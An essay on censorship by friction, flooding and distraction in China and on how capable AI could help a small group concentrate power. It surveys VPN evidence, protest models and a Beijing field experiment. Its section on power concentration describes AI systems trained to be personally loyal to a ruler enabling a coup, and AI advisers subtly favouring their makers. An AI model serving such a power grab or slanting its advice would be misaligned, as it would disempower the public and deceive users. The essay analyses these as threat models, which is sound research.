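# How AI could concentrate power through friction, flooding and distraction

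## Control by friction and the concentration of power

The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites and apps, including Google, Wikipedia, WhatsApp and *The New York Times*. People in China can still reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays internet traffic through a computer elsewhere to hide its real destination from the censors. Black-market providers advertise this access for 15 to 188 renminbi a month (roughly US$2 to US$26), according to Batke and Edelson in *IV. Evading the Locknet*, a chapter of their study of Chinese internet censorship. Most people never buy it. Batke and Edelson quote one user of such tools who tried to win over their parents. The family set up a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that China bans, but it was hard for three people to switch when everyone around them used the Chinese app WeChat and everything else happened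 there. The mother disapproved of censorship but lacked the motivation to get around it.

In that account, the small trouble of using a second app was enough to keep the mother on the first, without any threat, even though she had a willing helper and a working tool. Her case raises the questions of how much governments can control through such small troubles alone, and whether capable AI could strengthen this kind of control enough for a small group to gain power and keep it.

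### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts provided the terms for such cases, first in a Harvard dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), and then in *Censored* (2018), a book on the Chinese internet. She sorts methods of censorship by how they affect people.

Control by fear relies on the threat of punishment, so it works only on people who know what they must not say and what will happen if they say it. Roberts explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) that China aims it mainly at people with an audience. The authorities had jailed or reprimanded journalists, activists and social media users with large followings, while ordinary people who wrote about politics online ran little risk.

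Friction controls what people do by making an act take more time, money or effort, without making it impossible. Roberts's standard example is the blocking of foreign websites, which people can get around with a VPN for some money and effort. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, Roberts also listed deleting posts, rearranging search results and throttling, which means deliberately slowing a site or app instead of blocking it.

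Flooding means producing so much other material that it crowds out or dilutes the unwanted information. An example is the Fifty Cent Party, the nickname for government workers who write social media posts under false names. Roberts and two co-authors estimated that these workers write about 448 million posts a year, mostly cheerleading for the government, with bursts during crises. The usual purpose is to distract the public with another subject rather than argue about the unwanted one.

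These labels describe effects on people, so two can apply to the same measure. Deleting a post imposes friction on everyone who might have read it, and it may also frighten or anger its author. The labels also apply outside China. *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool*, an article in Tech Policy Press, uses them for attacks that overload Venezuelan news sites with traffic until the pages stop loading. Readers see a broken website and can't easily find out who caused the failure.

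### A tax instead of a ban

Censorship is porous when determined people can get around it and most people do not. Roberts argues in *Censored* that the gaps serve the government, although many observers have assumed that censorship cannot work if anyone can evade it. Porous censorship acts like a tax on information, whereas a ban aims to end all access. People who badly want foreign news spend the time and money to get it, and the rest pick something easier from an enormous supply of permitted material. The tax is regressive. Roberts told the US commission that people who evade the blocks have higher incomes and more education than people who do not, and that they are more likely to have travelled abroad or to work for a foreign company.

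One reason a ruler might choose friction over fear is that fear has to be visible, and visible censorship tells people that there is something worth finding. Roberts gave other reasons in an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*. A country that trades and exchanges students with the world cannot seal itself off as North Korea does without heavy economic losses. The central government also needs to hear bad news, and citizens who are afraid to complain will not report corrupt local officials. Political scientists call this bind the dictator's dilemma: too much repression can provoke the population, and it also deprives the ruler of information about them. Friction eases both problems because it lets some information through and is deniable. Readers who cannot tell whether a page is slow because of censorship or a technical fault have nobody to blame.

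Friction-based censorship is vulnerable to sudden demand for what it blocks, as Roberts said in a 2020 talk covered in Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Many more people go to the trouble of getting a VPN after a disaster, or when the government abruptly blocks an app they enjoy.

### The Great Firewall and the people who stay behind it

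The Great Firewall is the set of laws and equipment with which China controls traffic between its own networks and the rest of the internet. Devices on the network inspect packets of data and cut off or slow down connections to forbidden destinations. A VPN gets around this inspection by hiding the real destination. When a reader in China asks for *The New York Times*, the VPN sends the request to an intermediary called a proxy server, so the censors see only the proxy's address. The proxy fetches the page and passes it back. This works until the censors recognise the proxy and block its address too. Batke and Edelson explain that the censors therefore put much of their effort into finding proxies, by watching for suspiciously random traffic and sometimes by contacting a suspected server while posing as a customer.

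Users bear the burden of this contest. China's app stores carry only approved VPNs, which the state can almost certainly monitor. Anyone who wants another kind of circumvention tool (software that reaches blocked sites) has to hear of one by word of mouth, pay a stranger for it, and find a replacement when it stops working. Chinese apps for chat, video and search, by contrast, are easy to install.

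Estimates of how many people make the effort have varied tenfold. Batke and Edelson cite figures of about 30 percent of Chinese internet users for 2015 and 2018 and about 3 percent for 2022, after a crackdown that began in 2017. They warn that such estimates often rest on small samples or unexplained methods. A leak in September 2025 provided better evidence. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes the leaked material, more than 500 gigabytes of code, work logs and messages from Geedge Networks, a company that helps build the firewall, and from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some of Geedge's documents record internet traffic in and out of Xinjiang, the heavily policed region in the north-west, between January and July 2023.

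*Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) uses these records to set bounds on VPN use. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4 percent of the total, so VPN traffic to banned sites could not have exceeded that share, though the share of people using VPNs could have. Google had the most users of the foreign services that Geedge tracked, with connections from about 48,000 distinct internet addresses a day. Doubling that to allow for missing data gives a lower bound of about 100,000 daily VPN users, or 0.4 percent of the region's population. The paper concludes that the true share of people using VPNs was in the low single digits.

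Xinjiang is a poor sample of China, because the authorities there have severely punished people merely for having WhatsApp on their phones, and fear must lower usage. Still, if usage elsewhere were two or three times as high, it would probably remain below 10 percent. More fundamentally, traffic records cannot distinguish people who do not want foreign apps from people who want them but are frightened or cannot be bothered. For a few weeks in May and June 2023, the filters somehow failed to block WhatsApp, and its user numbers in the region rose by several orders of magnitude. This suggests that people there want such apps.

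A 2015 survey of urban residents, which Roberts analyses in *Censored*, gives more direct evidence of motive. Only 5 percent had ever crossed the firewall. Among internet users who knew that crossing was possible but had not done it, many said that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too bothersome, and very few mentioned fear. People in an authoritarian state may be reluctant to admit fear in a survey, but the pattern is consistent with the low price of VPNs and with how rarely people were punished for using them at the time.

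It may fit the present less well. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* relays reports of a coordinated campaign from early April 2026. According to the timeline in China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026), universities, hospitals and government offices have issued notices since September 2026 calling any VPN use illegal, whatever its purpose. The notices warn students that a record of use could cost them scholarships, postgraduate places and public-sector jobs. One reports that a university put a student on twelve months' probation for repeated use and for sharing screenshots in a dormitory chat. China Digital Times' weekly digest *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) reports, based on procurement notices, that 228 of 2,952 universities had bought or renewed systems for monitoring VPN use within a year. The digest describes a shift in emphasis from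 blocking people to investigating and catching them. Notices and purchases do not show how often punishment follows, but a student who avoids VPNs in late 2026 may well do so from fear of punishment, unlike the mother.

### Why rulers worry about collective action

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that the censors let much criticism of the government stand but removed material with collective-action potential, which is the capacity of a message or event to bring people together to act, whatever opinion it expresses. This policy makes sense for a ruler. Complaints help the central government see which officials are causing trouble, and even thousands of people who resent an official can do little about it until they learn of one another and gather.

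Friction suits this purpose because collective action needs many people. Censors can let some people learn the facts, as long as those people cannot reach enough of the others. In *Censored*, Roberts describes the firewall as "a porous but effective barrier between a skeptical class and the public", and the sceptics would need that public to have any larger political effect. The Signal chat was a small example of this, because evading censorship is less useful to one person when everybody they want to talk to is still subject to it.

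The research behind the book is limited evidence of how strongly friction holds down collective action. Roberts told Chen that it measured how censorship affects access to information, and that she could say little about how censorship affects action or opinion.

### Power concentration and three routes to it

Power concentration means that a small group comes to make most important decisions without effective checks by anyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. The paper calls power concentration extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse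 it. Ordinary dictatorships and monopolies also concentrate power, but most fall well short of this extreme.

People who study such dangers use threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about and what conditions each step needs. A threat model for election fraud, for example, would specify who alters which count, at what stage, and which observers would have to miss it. Spelling out the steps makes a vague worry testable, because if one step fails, the whole sequence may stop.

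Rose Hadshar describes three routes by which AI could concentrate power in *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers addressing large global problems. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize control of existing institutions. Coups have always needed soldiers who agree to take part, but a head of state with an army of AI systems trained to be personally loyal might need almost no human help. Another route is economic. If automation made most workers unnecessary and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would lose a self-interested reason to look after their citizens, and the owners of the AI could become rich enough to bypass institutions altogether.

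The remaining route is epistemic interference, which means weakening people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. Hadshar writes that this could happen if companies and governments hide what their AI systems can do, if change comes too fast for people to follow, if AI advisers subtly favour the firms that built them, or if powerful actors run personalised persuasion campaigns. Hadshar calls this the "least well-studied" of the routes and thinks it probably would not lead to extreme concentration on its own. It could still contribute, because people who do not see a power grab coming, or cannot organise against it, are easier to defeat.

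Control by friction belongs under epistemic interference. Hadshar does not list it there, but concedes that the list may have gaps. Unlike persuasion, friction does not have to change what people believe. The mother on WeChat already believed that censorship was bad, but that belief made no difference to what she did. Flooding can likewise keep people from finding the report, or one another, without changing anyone's opinion. Stead and Hobbs come closer to covering control by friction, since they include censorship and the algorithmic curation of information among the means of what they call epistemic disempowerment.

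### What would have to be true

The case for taking friction seriously as a danger rests on three claims. Regimes that control information today rely mainly on friction, flooding and distraction, and less on fear. Capable AI can scale up these methods. This kind of control can help a small group concentrate power.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. It is hard to establish from low VPN use alone that a regime relies on friction, because fear and lack of interest also keep use low, and the Chinese campaign of 2026 shows that a government can change its mix of methods within months. AI can probably write distracting posts more cheaply than a government clerk, but it may also make it easier for people to get information and organise, and Hadshar counts tools that help people reason and coordinate among the possible defences. The claim about power is the hardest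 to support, because most of the evidence on friction comes from a state whose rulers already held power when they built the firewall. That evidence bears far more on how a government keeps control than on how a small group might acquire it, and more on what people read than on what they then do.

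## Why small costs change what most people do

Many people in the 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers did not cross the firewall because they saw no need to or could not be bothered. In *Censored*, Roberts explains such answers through rational ignorance, the idea from economics that people choose to stay uninformed when learning about something would take more effort than it is worth to them.

Political news often has little practical value. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* states that information has no instrumental value (value as a means to something else) if it does not affect a person's choice. An office worker who learns that a distant minister took bribes will probably spend the next day as planned, because one citizen's anger will not remove the minister. A report of lead in the local tap water has practical value because it changes what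 the worker drinks.

Roberts combines this with the idea of elastic demand. Demand is elastic if a small rise in cost makes a large share of people give up. This tends to happen when there are plenty of substitutes, such as the permitted parts of the internet. In a sudden crisis demand becomes inelastic, because people want a particular piece of news that has no substitute.

### A reader's choice as a formula

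A simple model makes these ideas precise. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose each person puts a value *v* on reading a particular item, measured in the minutes of trouble they would accept to get it. Reaching the item takes *k* minutes, and the best available distraction is worth *a* minutes to them. They seek the item only if *v* is greater than *k* + *a*.

People differ in how much they care. Suppose that v follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that most people place a low value on the item and a few place a very high value on it. The share of people who seek it is then:

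share = exp(−(k + a) / m)

If m is 5 minutes on an ordinary day and there is no distraction (a = 0), 82 percent of people seek an item that takes 1 minute to reach. The share falls to 30 percent at 6 minutes and 5 percent at 15 minutes. If a crisis raises m to 15 minutes, 37 percent seek the item even when it takes 15 minutes to reach. If the government then floods their feeds with something worth 15 minutes to them, the share falls to 14 percent.

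Suppose also that a protest can start only if at least 25 percent of people have the information.

| Situation | m | k | a | Share who seek the item | Enough for protest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, low cost | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82% | Yes |
| Ordinary day, medium cost | 5 | 6 | 0 | 30% | Yes |
| Ordinary day, high cost | 5 | 15 | 0 | 5% | No |
| Crisis, high cost | 15 | 15 | 0 | 37% | Yes |
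| Crisis, high cost and flooding | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14% | No |

The share drops below 25 percent once k + a exceeds m times the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39m. On an ordinary day that is just under seven minutes, so a government could prevent the protest by raising k + a from six minutes to seven. In the crisis the limit rises to about 21 minutes, so a government that already imposes fifteen would have to add about six more. The formula treats minutes of friction and minutes of distraction the same, but the difference may matter a good deal in practice. Roberts argues that flooding is useful in a crisis because friction alone no longer holds people back, and because it does not draw attention to what the government wants to hide.

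With each extra minute of delay, 18 percent of the remaining readers give up on an ordinary day, but only 6 percent do in the crisis. When the item takes fifteen minutes to get on an ordinary day, 5 percent of people still seek it. On average, they would spend up to 20 minutes to get it, four times the average for the whole population. Friction therefore leaves the information with the people who care most about it, who may have little in common with everyone else.

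The exact shares depend on the exponential distribution. If everybody valued the item at exactly five minutes of their time, everyone would still seek it if it took four minutes to get, and nobody would if it took six. Under any distribution, however, a longer time or better distractions cannot increase the number of seekers, as long as they do not change how much people value the item.

### When knowing is enough

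The 25 percent line treats information as if it led directly to action. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman make a similar assumption in their theory of informational autocracy. *Informational Autocrats* (2019) describes rulers who stay in power by persuading the public that they govern well and mean well. The belief is false but reasonable given the information that reaches ordinary people. Such rulers rely much less on terror or ideology than earlier dictators did, because visible violence would spoil their image. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, for example, the intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage.

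Guriev and Treisman (2020) model this formally in *A theory of informational autocracy*. Citizens cannot directly observe whether their ruler is competent, so they infer it from their living standards, state propaganda, and what a small informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow the ruler. To prevent this, the ruler can pay for propaganda, censor the media, buy the elite's silence or equip the police to put down a revolt. Each of these uses money that could have raised living standards and so made the ruler look more competent.

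Guriev and Treisman's theory predicts where such regimes arise. In their 2018 draft of *Informational Autocrats*, repression remains cheaper in undeveloped countries, while in highly modern ones the informed elite is usually too large to silence. At middle levels of development, both democracy and informational autocracy are possible, depending on how well political messages reach ordinary citizens. In an earlier version of the model, set out in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent ruler can stay in power if economic shocks are not too large, and the ruler's reputation may even improve while living standards fall.

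The 2019 article also identifies two weaknesses of these regimes. A recession is hard to hide from people who have lost their jobs. Growth is dangerous too, because it enlarges the educated class, which then becomes more expensive to silence. The article predicts that continued modernisation eventually leads to democracy, as in Taiwan.

Guriev and Treisman support the assumption of a knowledge gap with Gallup World Poll data. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, but in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical and more aware of media censorship. This is good evidence that the gap exists, but it does not show that the gap keeps rulers in office.

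In this theory, friction is a cheap way to keep the elite's messages from the public. It could also help a ruler survive when the theory predicts otherwise. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a ruler loses power once citizens decide that the ruler is incompetent, but in reality friction may still keep those citizens from finding one another.

### When people wait for one another

Joining a small protest is much more dangerous than joining a large one, so even a person who wants the ruler gone has a good reason to stay home while the protest is small. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described this using a threshold, the number or proportion of other people who must join before a given person will.

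Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so a survey of their opinions would not have predicted the difference.

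This is a serious problem for the 25 percent line. Even if everyone in both squares had the same information, one crowd would riot while the other looked on. Whether a given share of informed people is enough depends on who they are and what they expect others to do.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses thresholds to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. He assumes that people weigh the social rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. They ignore the benefits of a new government, because one person has almost no influence on whether it comes. While the opposition looks weak, many of its sympathisers publicly support the regime. Kuran calls this preference falsification. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can lead a few of them to support it openly, and their example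 leads more to do the same.

Kuran's main case is Iran. In a September 1977 study, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989 and predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. That prediction has held up, but the theory is hard to test in advance because nobody can observe how close a society is to revolution.

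The political scientist Susanne Lohmann treats protests as a source of information. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations held in the East German city of Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In Lohmann's interpretation, the demonstrations undermined the regime by publicly revealing some of what people had not known about how bad it was. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November 1989, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell. The demonstrations later faded as they had less left to reveal.

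*Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) gives a small numerical example of how much expectations matter. Ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, which needs at least three of them to revolt. Each has a private cost of taking part, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and joins only if the chance of deciding the outcome is worth that cost. With the same people, costs and benefits, three different sets of expectations are stable. In the first, nobody ever takes part. Each person takes part with a probability of about 4 percent in the second and about 28 percent in the third.

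The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp disagreed with this approach, arguing that surveys from 1990 reveal more about the protesters than a model with unrealistic assumptions does, and that the protesters had overestimated their chances of success. Lohmann had already objected that respondents to such surveys knew the revolution had succeeded, which could easily have affected their memories.

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) examines what happens when people in this position get more news. Citizens want to know how strong the regime is, because a revolt against a strong regime needs more people. The regime can secretly spend resources to look stronger than it is. Media outlets pass on some of this exaggeration, and less reliable outlets pass on more. Citizens know the regime's strength is exaggerated but cannot work out by how much. If there are already many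 outlets, adding more can help the regime, because everyone's impression then clusters around the same inflated figure. Making outlets more reliable hurts the regime, and a given percentage rise in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage rise in the quantity of information.

Edmond's result applies better to state propaganda on many channels than to flooding with celebrity gossip. Every outlet in the model reports on the strength of the regime, and gossip contains no information about that.

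Friction can also keep people from learning how many others know what they know, a harm that the formula leaves out in all these models. Someone who reads foreign news alone through a VPN learns the facts, but not how many neighbours have read them too. People in a crowded public square can see at once how many others are informed. This helps explain why Chinese censors concentrated on posts that could lead to collective action.

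### Why a ruler might prefer a low barrier

*Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) makes a case for porous censorship that does not involve protest. In its model, each citizen decides whether to comply with the regime, and the truth about the regime is equally likely to be good or bad. Supporters comply unless they learn something bad. Opponents comply only if they learn something good from a source they trust, which excludes state media.

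Suppose that half the population supports the ruler and that foreign news is good for the ruler half the time. If the ruler blocks foreign media completely, only the supporters comply, so compliance is 50 percent. If access is unrestricted, everyone learns the truth and complies only when it is good, so compliance again averages 50 percent. The ruler can do better by making access just difficult enough that opponents still seek it out and supporters do not. The supporters then always comply and the opponents comply half the time, for an average of 75 percent. Foreign news can help the regime without praising it. Heo and Zerbini suggest that American reporting on gun violence or the opioid crisis can make China look better by comparison.

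The argument depends on opponents enjoying foreign content more than supporters do, even leaving aside its political information. Without that difference, undecided people would value the news most, and the firewall would no longer separate opponents from supporters. Heo and Zerbini predict that the strongest opponents will be among those who cross the firewall, and cite limited survey evidence for this. In their account, unlike Roberts's, the government benefits directly from the foreign content that some of its critics read.

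### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats m as fixed, but people's interest in news depends partly on habit. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes a field experiment in China in which free access alone did not lead people to seek out sensitive news, but temporary encouragement had a lasting effect. Long-running censorship may therefore lower m as well as raise k, in which case removing the barrier would not immediately bring readers back.

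The illustrative model also assumes that everybody knows the item exists. In the survey that Roberts analyses, only 60 percent of respondents had ever used the internet, and only 52 percent of those knew of the firewall and of ways around it, so only about 31 percent of respondents could have weighed whether getting around it was worthwhile. If only 31 percent of people in the model knew the item existed, 26 percent of the population would seek it when getting it took one minute, which is barely enough for a protest, and 9 percent would seek it when getting it took six minutes.

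Distrust can help or hurt the censor. Readers who only half believe a foreign source may value its reports half as much. If the average value m falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of people who accept a six-minute cost falls from 30 percent to 9 percent. Distrust also weakens propaganda, but entertainment can distract people whether or not they believe it. People who notice censorship, however, may suspect that the hidden item is important. In one of Roberts's experiments, people who met a block page were more likely to keep trying to read about the topic. A visible barrier can therefore raise an item's value v as well as its cost k.

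The largest omission may be that people tell each other what they read. Suppose each person has five randomly chosen friends, and everyone who reads the item tells all their friends. A person then stays uninformed only if neither they nor any of their friends seek it. If 5 percent of people seek the item, 26 percent end up informed, which is enough for the protest.

A person's friends are not a random sample, and people keep many things to themselves. Chen and Yang found that students in their experiment passed on little of what they learned, and calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained access to the open internet.

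Personal ties seem to have mattered more in East Germany. The Berlin School of Economics describes a study of 645 cities that mapped which pastors knew each other from earlier in their careers. A city with such a link to another city was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a protest the following week. Because protests were rare, this was an increase of more than 60 percent. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* (Klein and Marx, 2017) presents a simulation that is consistent with this, in which people in less mobile societies systematically underestimate the potential for political change.

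## Blocking, slowing and taxing access to information

Between 2015 and 2017, Chen and Yang directly tested whether small obstacles keep people from information by removing them for randomly chosen students in Beijing and tracking what they read. Most of these students ignored blocked news even with free access, which suggests that the obstacles alone don't explain why so few people in China read it.

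### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates, 1,490 from one of China's top universities and the rest from a slightly lower-ranked one. The invitations described a study of students' beliefs and behaviour in an age of globalisation and did not mention circumvention tools, so students who wanted blocked news had no special reason to join. A first survey found that 331 students already used such tools. The researchers followed these students for comparison and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

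| Group | Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement for 4 months | Activated the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No | n/a |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes | n/a |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No | 55% |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes | 69% |
| Existing users | 331 | Had their own tools | No | n/a |

The students with access received a premium circumvention tool that normally cost US$25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by default on phones and computers. They no longer had to pay, put up with a slow connection or look for a seller they could trust. The tool's server recorded about 1.5 billion clicks on foreign sites, so the results on reading do not depend on students' memories. The user agreement disclosed this logging, which could have made students cautious, but 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women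 still used the tool to look at pornography at least once.

Only 55 percent of the access-only students activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. To disguise the purpose of the study, the researchers had also given 100 randomly chosen students a year's subscription to the Chinese video service Youku, and 86 percent of them activated it within a week. Students evidently noticed free offers in their messages but were less interested in the tool.

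Of the access-only students who activated the tool, 27 percent made little use of it. The rest spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, with Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter at the top of the list. Fewer than 5 percent of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. These shares imply that at most about 2 percent of all the students who received only free access became regular readers of foreign news. That share did not rise over the months.

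The researchers could not see what students read on Google or Facebook because of encryption, so some students may have found political material there. But the access-only students did not spend more time on foreign sites in weeks with more politically sensitive news, which suggests that they were not following that news elsewhere either.

### Ten dollars' worth of encouragement

The encouragement came in newsletters every two weeks. For the first two months, these described blocked news sites and explained that foreign and Chinese outlets often report sensitive events differently. These early newsletters had no visible effect on what students read.

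For the next two months, the newsletters contained quizzes. In each of the four rounds, students earned US$2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. One question was about the share of China's groundwater that was polluted. Among encouraged students who had activated the tool, time spent reading the newspaper rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

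The payments ended in March 2016, but the reading continued until the experiment ended in April 2017. Over that period, encouraged students spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the newspaper than access-only students did, counting those who never activated the tool as zero. This is not much time, but Chen and Yang note that paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's website.

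The students also read more when there was more censored news. Their reading time was 157 percent above average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and others, and 180 percent above average when Donald Trump spoke by phone with the president of Taiwan. Around the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which the Chinese media barely mentioned, encouraged students spent about 9 minutes on the newspaper and access-only students about 2, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

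When the free subscriptions expired, the researchers offered to renew them for US$4.50 a month, and about 23 percent of the encouraged students paid. In total, 52 percent were likely to keep some form of access, including those who planned to buy a different tool. Foreign news cannot explain all of this demand, since nearly 21 percent of the access-only students also intended to keep their access, though almost none of them had used it to read foreign news.

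### Why free access was not enough

In terms of the previous section's illustrative model, the experiment cut the cost *k* to almost nothing. If opening an article took one minute and nothing else competed for the student's attention, a readership of 2 percent would mean that the average student thought the article was worth about 15 seconds of effort. With so little friction left, the low readership must come mostly from low interest or attractive alternatives.

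Chen and Yang think that students underestimated the value of foreign news. Students who were encouraged to read it came to trust foreign outlets more and Chinese outlets less, and were willing to pay 34 percent more for a circumvention tool. Ignorance of internet censorship is a poor explanation, because fewer than 1 percent of students had been unaware of it and newsletters that only provided information had no effect. Chen and Yang also doubt that fear was the main obstacle, since US$2.50 would be unlikely to persuade a frightened student to take a serious risk. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a request from university researchers may have made the site seem safer to visit.

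Other explanations also fit the lasting effect. Students may have formed a habit, or the first visit to a foreign news site may have taken a mental effort that later visits did not. Chen and Yang acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to tell these apart.

The experiment also left out the people with the strongest demand. At the top university, 22 percent of participating students already used a circumvention tool. The random assignment covered only students who did not already use one, who were presumably less interested to begin with. The result therefore shows what happens when a government or charity gives access to people who have not sought it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to existing users if access became harder.

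The experiment also does not show why demand was low. Years of censorship could have caused it, as Yang suggested to the American Economic Association, because Chinese students of this generation had grown up with a censored internet. To test this, researchers would need similar students who had grown up without the firewall. Four months of encouragement raised demand, but this does not prove censorship had lowered it, since many people in uncensored countries also take little interest in political news unless someone pays them to read it.

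Chen and Yang suggest why the firewall might matter even when few people want to cross it. In an open market, *The New York Times* could advertise to Chinese readers, give away subscriptions and run quizzes of its own, but the firewall makes such a campaign extremely expensive. It therefore taxes publishers as well as readers, which could hold down demand even among people who never consider getting a VPN.

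### What the new readers did with the news

In the final survey, the students who received both access and encouragement answered an average of 0.9 more questions correctly, out of seven about recent censored events, than students without exposure. They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China during the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.

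They also became more pessimistic about China's economy, but not always more accurate. They forecast that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, while other students forecast about 3,363. The index ended the year at 3,307, closer to the other students' forecast.

The experiment also provides evidence on how censorship affects action, about which Roberts's research on access could show little. The newly exposed students reported discussing politics more often, but they were no more likely to report joining protests or voting in local elections. The largest change in their plans was a greater intention to go abroad. About 21 percent of unexposed students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among the newly exposed. A ruler may find it easier to tolerate critics who emigrate than those who organise.

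These are self-reports from students at two universities, and 24 percent of participants did not complete the final survey. The dropout rate was similar across the groups, so dropouts are less likely to explain the differences.

Students also told their roommates less than one might expect. The two universities house undergraduates in rooms of four, so the researchers could compare students whose roommates did and did not read foreign news. Among untreated students, 56 percent of those with no treated roommate answered the Panama Papers question correctly, compared with 78 percent of those with one treated roommate. The difference was smaller for most other events. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published article, reports that having a roommate who read foreign news and knew of an event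 made a student 12.7 percentage points more likely, on average, to know of it too.

Chen and Yang suggest several reasons. People who have not heard of an event do not know to ask about it, so the informed roommate has to raise the subject. Talking about censored news may also feel riskier than reading it alone, and informed students tended to assume that everybody else already knew.

This changes a calculation in the previous section, which assumed that readers tell all their friends. If 5 percent of people seek an item and everyone has five randomly chosen friends, 26 percent end up informed. If each reader has only a 12 percent chance of telling any given friend, the figure falls to about 8 percent. Clustering of users among friends would probably reduce it further. Three quarters of existing users in the study had at least one roommate who also used a circumvention tool, so many of the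 people they could most easily tell already had access.

Chen and Yang then simulated what would happen if every student at these universities received free access. The share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, the share would rise by another 30 points, to 98 percent, and would stay above 90 percent after the subsidy ended. About half of the increase in knowledge would come from roommates.

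The second result shows how much the firewall may depend on low demand, but the forecast is fragile. It concerns an unusually famous event and assumes that the government would do nothing while an entire student population started reading *The New York Times*. Chen and Yang themselves expect that such wide access would provoke a crackdown.

### Surveys, Twitter and weekend moderators

Roberts's evidence covers a broader population than two universities, but it comes from comparing people and places without random assignment. In the 2015 survey, 5 percent of urban residents had crossed the firewall at least once, roughly one in six of those who knew it was possible.

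*Censored* reports that people who crossed the firewall were more likely to be young, politically aware and able to read English. These traits make it easier to use a VPN and also make foreign news more attractive, so the survey cannot separate the effects of difficulty and interest. The reasons people gave for not crossing were also mixed. Some did not know how or found it too bothersome, which is friction, while others said they had no reason to, which reflects the low demand that Chen and Yang found.

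Very few non-users mentioned fear, though some may have hidden it. Chen and Yang tested for this kind of concealment among their students. They asked half of them directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half received the same statement in a list and reported only how many items they agreed with, which hid each person's answer. The estimated share without complete trust was 68.9 percent by the direct question and 69.7 percent by the list. These students were apparently willing to admit something more sensitive than a fear of using VPNs, though a cross-section of city dwellers may have been more guarded.

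Twitter use in mainland China and Hong Kong gives an idea of how much difference the firewall makes. China has blocked Twitter on the mainland since 2009, but people in Hong Kong could reach it freely in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, counted users whose posts carried a location tag. They estimated that about 90,000 people a day posted from Hong Kong, or 1.7 percent of its internet users, and about 160,000 from the mainland, or 0.026 percent. The share in Hong Kong was about 65 times as high.

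A summary of *Censored* gives the mainland figure as 0.2 percent, which would make the difference about eightfold. The lower figure matches the article's counts, since 160,000 is 0.026 percent of some 611 million people. The share of Twitter that the sample covered affects the estimates of total users but not the ratio, provided that people in both places were equally likely to tag their location.

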